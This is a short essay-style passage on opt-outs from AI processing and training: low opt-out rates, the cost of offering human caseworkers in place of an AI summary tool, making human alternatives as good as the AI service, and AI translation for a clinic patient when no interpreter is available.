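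In England, only about one in twenty patients has opted out of having confidential health records used for research and planning. If opt-outs from AI training were as rare, companies could respect them all and still have plenty of data. But a low opt-out rate can mean that people never heard they had a choice, and the groups missing from training data may have the best reasons to stay out of it. A company could instead recruit people from those groups, explain the risks and pay them properly. This costs more than taking everyone's recordings, but it doesn't depend on people failing to object.

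Letting people opt out of AI processing requires a human alternative, which costs money. In the Home Office pilot, the summary tool saved 23 minutes a case. If one in twenty of 100,000 applicants a year asked for a caseworker to read their interview without it, the extra reading would take about 1,900 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. That seems little extra work for letting people choose how an official reads what may be the most important interview of their lives. If half the applicants asked, it would take over 19,000 hours, and the department would need to hire about a dozen people or make everyone wait longer.

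A human alternative to an AI service also has to be as good. A welfare office could technically offer one by making a single clerk available on Tuesday mornings. Applicants would soon accept the software, and the office could cite how few people saw the clerk as evidence that nobody wanted one. The office should publish waiting times and error rates for both options, since tired caseworkers also make mistakes.

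Sometimes no equally good alternative exists. A clinic may have AI translation for a Rohingya patient today but no human interpreter until Friday. Forbidding the AI would leave her without treatment until then. The doctor should tell her that the translation may contain mistakes and let her wait for the interpreter if her condition allows. If she uses the AI, the clinic can translate the conversation without keeping the recording or letting anyone train a model on it.
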